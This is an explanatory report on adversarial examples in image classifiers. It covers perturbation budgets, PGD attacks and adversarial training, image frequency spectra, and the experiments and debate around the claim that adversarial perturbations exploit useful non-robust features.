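# Adversarial Vulnerability, Image Frequencies and Non-Robust Features

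## What are adversarial examples and image frequencies?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The adversarial perturbation is the adversarial example minus the original input. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable copy that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, they made almost invisible changes to photographs that a network had recognised correctly, and the network then labelled every one "ostrich".

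A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The classifier uses these values to compute one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples.

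This report discusses three kinds of model. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image and combines their responses over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of every patch using information from the other patches. A vision-language model processes images and text together. CLIP, for instance, scores how well a caption fits a picture.

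Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

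The perturbation budget makes "slightly" precise by setting the largest change an attacker may make. Write δ for the perturbation and δᵢ for the change to the i-th number in the image. An L-infinity budget limits the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An L2 budget limits the total length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 is common. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary images, draws on 98 published CIFAR-10 models tested at the L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 tested at the L2 budget of 0.5.

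The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to 8/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every number by about 2.3/255, or a single number by half the brightness range. Both budgets are imperfect stand-ins for "too small to notice". Some CIFAR-10 images altered within a standard budget fool people as well. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives this as part of the reason why accuracy under attack seems to have a ceiling near 90 percent, however large models and training sets grow.

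An attacker who has access to the model can find a perturbation within the budget by using the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed doing this in one step, by moving every number by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

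Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead, and it has become the usual method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves each number by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls back any number that has strayed outside the budget. Then the cycle repeats, often 20 times or so. For an L2 budget the attacker replaces the signs with the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that class, where the ordinary attack raises the loss for the correct one.

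PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry's group had some evidence that it comes close. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Evaluators today tend to prefer AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to any single attack.

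Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. Szegedy and colleagues measured this effect, called transfer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered images so that one small network misclassified all of them. A second network of a different size misclassified 20.3 percent of the same images, but made no errors on images with random noise of greater average size. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, at 6.6 percent. Some transfer remained even when the two networks were trained on separate halves of the training data. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are accidents of a single training run.

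The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD has found. The result is an adversarially trained model; a standard model, by contrast, has trained only to be accurate on ordinary inputs. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46 percent of test images correctly under their strongest attacks, and about 64 percent when the attacker had to rely on transfer from another model. That was a record in 2017 and still left more than half of the images open to attack.

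### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how a change of 3 percent or less in each brightness value can matter. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products.

Suppose a linear model takes a 224-by-224 colour image and computes a single score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". An attacker who wants to lower the score should lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each of these moves then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs, weights of average size m and an L-infinity budget of ε, the total shift is

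ε × m × n = 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7.

If the score started at 2, it ends at about −2.7. Under the usual conversion to probabilities, confidence in "cat" falls from 88 percent to 6 percent. A smaller change would also have flipped the classification. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change per input that exactly reverses a linear score, in this case from 2 to −2. The change is twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is a little under 7/255.

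Random changes of the same size barely change the score, because about half of them push it up and half push it down. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001, random changes of plus or minus 8/255 typically shift the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack. Szegedy's group saw a similar gap with real networks. The networks still labeled about half of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

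The effect on the score depends on the number of inputs. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the same weights and budget would move the score by less than 0.1. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model with fewer inputs would need larger weights to produce scores of the same size. Real linear models do fail in this way. Goodfellow's group trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 percent on ordinary digits to 99 percent after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel. That budget is large, but people can still read the perturbed digits.

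It is less clear how far this argument applies to deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly a linear model within each one. If linearity alone explained adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial example should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they usually do not, and that moving in the direction of the one-step attack crosses more boundaries between regions than moving in a random direction. So the sum shows that small changes can add up to a large effect, but it does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, or what patterns in the image those weights respond to.

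### Images as sums of stripes

One way to describe such patterns is by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. In a row of eight pixels, a slow ramp might have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, while an alternating pattern might have the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on. The ramp changes a lot in total but does so gradually, so it is mostly low-frequency. The alternating pattern reverses at every pixel, which is the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. After a crude blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour, the ramp is still a ramp, but the alternating pattern becomes uniform grey.

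The Fourier transform makes this exact by splitting an image into a weighted sum of sinusoids, or smooth waves (Fleet and Jepson, *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, 2005). In two dimensions, each wave is a pattern of soft light and dark stripes covering the whole image. It has a direction, a spacing, a strength, and an offset that sets where the stripes fall. The finer the stripes, the higher the frequency. The transform has one coefficient per pixel and loses no information, so its inverse rebuilds the image exactly. Because each wave covers the whole image, no single coefficient records where something is. A wavelet transform keeps that information by splitting the image by both scale and position.

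Some researchers use the closely related discrete cosine transform, which is also the basis of JPEG compression. For a row x₀, …, x_{N−1}, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, define the coefficient at frequency k as

g[k] = λₖ Σₙ xₙ cos( (2n+1)kπ / 2N ),

where λₖ is a fixed scaling factor. The two transforms agree on what is slow and what is fast, though the exact shares differ. In the ramp above, the slowest cosine accounts for almost 99 percent of the variation around the average. The slowest Fourier wave accounts for only about 65 percent, because the Fourier transform treats the row as if it repeated, and the jump from 0.8 back to 0.1 then counts as a sharp edge. For the alternating pattern it is the Fourier transform that gives the cleaner answer: all of the variation falls on its fastest wave, against 82 percent on the fastest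 cosine.

Low-pass filtering keeps an image's low frequencies, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image, which leaves a blurred picture. High-pass filtering keeps only the high frequencies, which leaves faint edges and texture on a flat background. The experimenter chooses the cutoff, so "low" and "high" can mean different ranges in different experiments. For example, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) keep a square block of frequencies and report its width in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

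### Where the energy lies

The energy of an image at a given frequency is the squared size of its coefficient there, and the spectrum shows how the energy is spread across frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Skies, walls and faces change gradually, and edges take up little of the picture. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, reports that the energy of typical photographs at frequency f falls off roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the energy to about a quarter. If that rule held exactly for a 224-by-224 image, the lowest 5 percent of the frequencies would carry about 70 percent of the energy, excluding the average brightness.

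Energy is similarly concentrated in small images. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found that the 5 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, out of 3,072, account for 90 percent of the variance. These directions overlap heavily with the low frequencies. The remaining 10 percent could still help tell a cat from a dog, because energy measures how much images vary, not how much that variation reveals about the label.

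Perturbations have frequency spectra, just as images do. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a common method to compute them: run PGD on many images, take the Fourier transform of each perturbation, average the sizes of the coefficients, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes it easy to compare the shapes of two models' spectra, but it removes information about how large the perturbations were.

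Parseval's theorem links these spectra to the budgets. With suitable scaling, the squared L2 length of an image or a perturbation equals both the sum of its squared pixel values and the sum of the squared magnitudes of its frequency coefficients, because the Fourier transform in effect only rotates the axes, which preserves length. An L2 budget therefore limits the total energy of a perturbation but lets the attacker put that energy at any frequencies. The same amount of energy is a larger relative change at high frequencies, where a photograph has little energy of its own, than at low frequencies, where it has much more. An L-infinity budget has no equally simple equivalent in terms of frequency, because it limits each pixel rather than each frequency.

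Two explanations of adversarial examples build on these ideas. The non-robust features hypothesis, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that people do not perceive but that do predict the correct label. The frequency explanation is that these patterns lie largely in the fine, high-frequency detail of images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats this as generally true of convolutional networks, while Maiya and colleagues call it a misconception.

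## Can a network learn to classify from adversarial perturbations alone?

If the non-robust features hypothesis is right, a perturbation that changes a network's answer from "frog" to "horse" should contain some of what distinguishes horses from frogs in the data, even though people see only noise. A second network should then be able to learn from such perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks entirely on mislabelled adversarial examples, and these networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

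*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes adversarial vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Some of these patterns are easy to alter, and an attacker can change the classifier's prediction by altering them.

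### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in this framework, is any function f that takes an image and returns a number. How furry an animal looks could be one, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that nobody has a name for. Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Write E for the average over the data. Then:

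- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget.
- f is a useful non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The minimum stands for the attacker, who picks the worst perturbation separately for each image.

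Suppose each input consists of two measurements. Feature 1 has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Feature 2 has means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.03. After rescaling, E[ y · f(x) ] is 0.71 for feature 1 and 0.96 for feature 2, so feature 2 is more useful. If an attacker can change either measurement by up to 0.2, feature 1 drops to 0.57 and is still useful, but feature 2 drops to −0.96, because 0.2 is the distance between its two class means. So only feature 1 is robust. This depends on the attacker's budget. If the limit were 0.05, feature 2 would keep a value of about 0.48 and would also count as robust.

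A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights w and takes the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ),

where b is a constant. Standard training lowers a loss that falls as this total correlates better with the label, so it favours feature 2. Adversarial training makes it costly to rely on feature 2, because the attack reverses it.

The definitions are slightly too broad. A robust feature with an irrelevant but easily altered quantity added to it would also count as useful and non-robust, which Ilyas and colleagues did not intend. They point out that a network could not learn to classify from changes to the irrelevant quantity, so their experiments with mislabelled images test for a stronger property than the definitions require.

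### Taking non-robust features out of the training data

Nobody can list the features that a deep network uses, let alone delete some of them from a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues worked instead with the activations in a network's penultimate layer. These are the numbers from which the network computes its class scores as weighted sums, so they play the role of the features f above. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was:

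1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers) at an L2 budget of 0.5. Write g(x) for its penultimate-layer activations on image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random.
3. Starting from x₀, adjust the pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the adjusted image.
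4. Put x_r into the new training set with the label y.

The result is called a robustified dataset. The adversarially trained network responds to x_r much as it does to x, so the features it uses still predict the label. Everything else in x_r should be left over from x₀, which is unrelated to the label. This assumes that the adjustments in step 3 do not disturb other features, which cannot be checked directly.

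As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The resulting images looked more like x₀ than like x. They then trained new networks on each dataset in the standard way and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
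| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on the robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on robustified images, without any adversarial examples, produced a partly robust network. Changing the data therefore reduces vulnerability, so the standard training procedure is not its only cause. The robustness seems to be real. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points, and networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images did not simply encode the original network's weights. Starting from random noise instead of x₀ raised accuracy under the larger attack to 29.40 percent.

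The new network's 48 percent is still well below the adversarially trained network's 82 percent. Part of the gap is due to overfitting. At the 0.25 budget, the new network correctly classified 77 percent of its training images under attack, but only 62 percent of unseen images made by the same procedure. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity budgets and found a steeper drop in accuracy. Their network trained on robustified images classified 84.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and 42.2 percent under attack at 3/255. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. To find out why, they ran the procedure again, this time matching the activations of the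 network trained on robustified images. The new images looked like their starting points, just as the control images had, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford's group argue that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, in which case no training set can force a network to learn only the robust combination. If so, the robustified dataset discourages the use of non-robust features but does not remove them.

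### Training on the wrong labels

The more surprising experiment does the opposite and leaves only the non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard network on ordinary images. For each training image x with label y, they chose a target class t and ran PGD for 100 steps to find a perturbation within an L2 budget of 0.5 that made the network classify x as t. They labeled the altered image t. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

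They chose the targets in two ways. Random targets are drawn independently for each image. About one image in ten then keeps its true label by chance, which is just enough that the visible content doesn't help predict the label. Deterministic targets give each image the label of the next class in the list, so every frog is labelled "horse" and every horse is labelled "ship". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

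| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 percent accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it are dogs. If each class contributes the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58 percent. But the mislabelled data would not teach a network to do that, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common, and the deterministic rule gives the many dog images the label of another class.

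The deterministic version is the stricter test because, with random targets, robust features could still contribute to the network's accuracy. Pictures that look like frogs appear under every label, so a network gains nothing by learning what frogs look like. Only what the perturbation added consistently predicts the label. But the perturbation may also have shifted some robust features slightly towards the target, and a network could learn from those shifts.

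With deterministic targets, robust features mislead the network. Everything that looks like a frog in the training set is labeled "horse", so a network can do well in training by learning just that. Such a network would then classify an ordinary test image of a frog as a horse. Relying slightly on the features that the perturbations changed would not be enough to correct this, so a network that classifies ordinary frogs correctly must have given those features more weight than the robust ones.

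The network trained on deterministic targets gave the correct label for 43.7 percent of test images and the label assigned by the rule for 16.2 percent. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on the resulting images was correct on only 5.8 percent and followed the rule on 65.5 percent. That makes sense, since an adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features, so perturbations made from its gradients should add little of them. With random targets, perturbations from an adversarially trained network still led to 25.2 percent accuracy, well above chance, which suggests that robust features do leak a little into the random version.

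Held-out images from the same source also have wrong labels, so they give no obvious point at which to stop training. The researchers therefore reported accuracy at the end of training, not the highest accuracy reached during it. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The random-target network scored 55 percent and the deterministic one 44 percent, so the result does not come from overuse of the original test set.

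Other groups have found the same effect, though its size varies. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4 percent with deterministic ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used a wider network and got corresponding figures of 77.1 and 42.8 percent with L2 perturbations, and 77.2 and 51.5 percent with L-infinity ones. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels gave 54.9 percent with random targets but only 16.8 percent with deterministic ones. The deterministic test failed with L-infinity perturbations on MNIST digits, where accuracy was 89.1 percent with random targets but 10.3 percent with deterministic ones, about chance level.

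In all of these experiments, the perturbations were added to real photographs or digits. Kumano's group also added them to random noise, so that the new network never saw a natural image during training. This rules out some accidental help, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture. Networks trained this way correctly classified 28 to 33 percent of ordinary MNIST digits and 26 to 30 percent of the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets have ten classes, so chance would be about 10 percent. On CIFAR-10 the networks did no better than chance. Kumano's group suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for what a network learns on one to carry over to the other. For colour photographs, then, there is evidence that a network can learn from perturbations added to images, even misleading images, but not yet that it can learn from perturbations without them.

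### What a perturbation contains

For simple networks it is possible to prove that perturbations contain information about the classes. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied two-class problems and networks with a single hidden layer. They assumed that the layer is wide enough for each unit to change very little during training, which makes the mathematics close to that of a linear model. With the simplest loss, a one-step perturbation of the training image xₙ then points in the direction

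(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a small remainder,

or the exact opposite, depending on the attacker's target. Here T is the training time, N the number of training images, yₖ the label (+1 or −1) of image xₖ, and Φ a positive number that is larger when xₖ resembles xₙ.

The perturbation is roughly the sum of all the training images of one class minus the sum of all those of the other. It therefore summarizes the labelled dataset, even though it may look like noise. A second network that trains on many such perturbations is learning indirectly from the original images and their correct labels. Kumano's group proved that the second network classifies an input the same way as the first if the input meets three conditions. Roughly, the input must lie far enough from the boundary between the classes for each network, and the leading terms of the two networks' scores must have the same sign. The result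 covers training on perturbations alone and training on mislabelled adversarial examples. The conditions are easier to meet when the input has more dimensions.

This proof holds for any data, whereas the same researchers' earlier theory required unrealistically small perturbations and training images that were almost at right angles to one another. Its main limitation is the kind of network it covers. The features in the formula are sums of whole images, whereas a deep network probably uses patterns built up over many layers. The proof makes it much less surprising that a network can learn from perturbations, but it does not predict how well a ResNet-50 should do.

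### Why perturbations transfer

The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that fools one network by altering those features can also fool the other.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They used a ResNet-50 to make the deterministic dataset, trained a network of each architecture on it, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard networks of the same five architectures. Architectures that learned better from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only cases in which the fooled network chose the attacker's target class.

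Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture similar to a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. The hypothesis can hold even if some adversarial perturbations don't work through useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some may not.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two metrics

To see exactly where the vulnerability comes from, Ilyas and colleagues analysed a problem simple enough to solve with algebra. The two classes are equally common, and inputs in class y follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The covariance records how much the measurements vary within a class. The best classifier is then

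C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ ).

If the measurements vary independently, this rule gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. A measurement with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if its variance is even smaller.

The two-feature example from earlier is a problem of this kind. Feature 1 gets a weight of 1/1² = 1, and feature 2 gets 0.1/0.03² ≈ 111. For inputs in the positive class the score averages

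1 × 1 + 111 × 0.1 ≈ 12.1,

with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The average is nearly three and a half standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right about 99.97 percent of the time. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 does best by moving directly against the weights. This lowers the score by 0.2 times the length of the weight vector, or about 22.2, and the average falls to −10.1. Accuracy is then about 0.2 percent. A classifier that used feature 1 alone would be right only 84 percent of the time, but the same attack would reduce that only to 79 percent.

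The classifier in effect measures the size of a change v by the Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), which scales the change by how much each feature normally varies. A change of 0.2 is 6.7 standard deviations in feature 2 but only a fifth of one in feature 1. The attacker is limited by L2 distance, which treats both changes as the same size. It looks for changes that are small in L2 but large in Mahalanobis distance, and the directions of these changes are the non-robust features.

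Ilyas and colleagues made this precise for an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation instead of obeying a fixed budget. The attack raises the loss by

tr[ ( I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where d is the number of measurements, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. For a given total variance, this is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the two metrics then agree up to a constant. In the two-feature example with C = 2,000, the attack adds about 4.1 to the loss. If the two features shared the same total variance equally, it would add only 0.004. The loss here measures how improbable the model finds an input, and μ does not appear in the formula, so the result does not directly give the number of wrong labels.

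Adversarial training in this model learns the correct means but overstates the variances, and it does so most for the features that vary least. The learned covariance is

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With perturbations of typical size 0.2, the standard deviation that the model learns for feature 2 rises from 0.03 to about 0.23, while that of feature 1 barely changes, from 1 to 1.04. The weight on feature 2 falls from 111 times that on feature 1 to about twice. The resulting classifier is right 89 percent of the time on ordinary inputs and 77 percent under attack. So in this example robustness costs about 11 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. This need not always happen: Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training fails to find it.

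The same example reproduces the experiment with deterministic labels. When every input is moved by 0.2 towards the other class and its label is swapped, feature 2 matches the new labels while feature 1 still matches the old ones. A classifier trained on this data learns weights of about −1 for feature 1 and 111 for feature 2. The weight on feature 1 has the wrong sign, but the classifier is still right on 99.8 percent of ordinary inputs because feature 2 outweighs feature 1. The balance between the two kinds of feature must be much less one-sided in photographs, since the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 43.7 percent.

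### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and vehicles, where a pattern that predicts the label might only reflect how people collected the pictures. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026). They used five datasets from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (X-rays), OctMNIST (eye scans), OrganSMNIST (CT) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). The experiments used convolutional networks, images of 32 by 32 pixels and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

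Networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples did well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24 percent accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11 percent, and 81.62 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features, but probably not most of it. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 changed the individual scores but not the overall result.

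Mouton's group also trained networks adversarially, to see how much accuracy a network loses when it relies mainly on robust features. Accuracy fell by between 2 and 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55 to 76.08 percent on PathMNIST and from 82.90 to 72.60 percent on OctMNIST. But under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57 and 74 percent accuracy, while the other networks fell to practically zero.

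When the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other non-adversarial corruptions, the adversarially trained networks instead outperformed the standard ones on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. The standard network averaged 24.89 percent on PathMNIST and 27.72 percent on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained one averaged 45.78 and 60.90 percent. A hospital whose scans closely match the training data would therefore get more correct answers from a network that uses non-robust features, but a hospital with a different scanner might well get fewer. The claim about a different scanner is an extrapolation, since the corruptions were artificial and the study did not include images from a second hospital. The researchers also did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, which could have narrowed the gap.

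## Do all adversarial perturbations carry useful features?

A network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from mislabelled adversarial examples, so at least some adversarial perturbations contain useful features. Others might be "bugs", quirks of one particular network that are unrelated to how the classes really differ. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the non-robust features hypothesis. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of the commenters' attempts at replication failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the experiments with mislabelled images from scratch and got them to work. The argument was therefore mostly about interpretation. The original group, with a different first author, answered every comment in *Discussion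 and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

### Leakage from robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the accuracy with random targets could come from robust features that the perturbations shifted towards the target. He trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so he could calculate exactly how far an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25 can move it, and confirm that the features are robust. He then trained a new linear classifier on only these ten scores for each mislabelled image.

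This classifier got 23.5 percent of ordinary test images right after training on random targets and 6.81 percent after training on deterministic targets. Guessing would get 10 percent. Ilyas's group reported a total accuracy of 63.3 percent on CIFAR-10 with random targets, so leakage would explain about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. The share could be larger, because a linear classifier with ten inputs can use only some of what leaks. Goh instead compares the 23.5 percent with a total of 88 percent, which seems to be the result for Restricted ImageNet.

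Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was one of their reasons for making the deterministic dataset, and gave an example. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero among them. The attack pushes every one of them towards "cat", so the values become 1.1 and −0.9, and their average becomes 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1. This difference is small, but it has the same sign as in ordinary images.

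Now suppose that every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". After the attack, the feature is 0.9 in images labelled "dog" and −0.9 in images labelled "cat". It predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that relies on it will classify ordinary cats as dogs and ordinary dogs as cats. Leakage therefore cannot explain the 43.7 percent accuracy with deterministic targets. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy.

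### What counts as a non-robust feature

Goh's other comment concerns the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), he considers features that are weighted sums of the input. If a is the list of weights, the usefulness of such a feature under an L2 attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s,

where ε is the budget and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. The first term is the ordinary correlation with the label, and the second is what the attacker can take away.

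Goh applied this to the frog and truck images in CIFAR-10, looking at the main directions in which they vary. The high-frequency directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly both useful and fragile. However, he found two ways to make features that were both useful and fragile.

A feature can be useful but easy to attack if it combines many weak signals. Take 100 independent measurements, each with class means of +0.01 and −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measurement has a correlation of 0.20 with the label, but their sum has a correlation of 0.89. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can change the sum's correlation to −0.89. The sum is close to what Ilyas's group meant by a non-robust feature, since it does help to tell the classes apart.

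The other way to get a useful non-robust feature is to mix a robust feature with one unrelated to the label. For example, suppose a robust measurement has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second measurement, unrelated to the label, has a standard deviation of 0.03. Adding 20 times the second measurement to the first gives a feature whose correlation with the label is 0.65, which the same attack reduces to −1.96. This mixture also meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust measurement and the added one only makes it fragile.

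This kind of feature led Ilyas's group to concede that their definitions are too broad, and they rely on their experiments with mislabelled images to rule it out. Goh was surprised that the version of these experiments with deterministic targets can separate the two kinds, and said that finding a definition that does the same is an open problem.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the formal definition of non-robust features "vacuous". For any robust feature, one can write down a second function that has the same value on every image that occurs but a very different value on images right next to them. This function is just as useful but is not robust. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition, and one can't learn anything about a particular dataset from it without also specifying which functions a network can learn. Ilyas's group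 did not answer this objection directly. The objection is weaker against the experiments, because odd behaviour that occurs only outside the data would not help a second network with ordinary photographs. The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on those experiments, with little support from the definitions.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

Eric Wallace doubted that the perturbations were needed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1 percent test accuracy. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, and labeled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on this set reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the ordinary test set, even though none of its training images were perturbed or correctly labeled.

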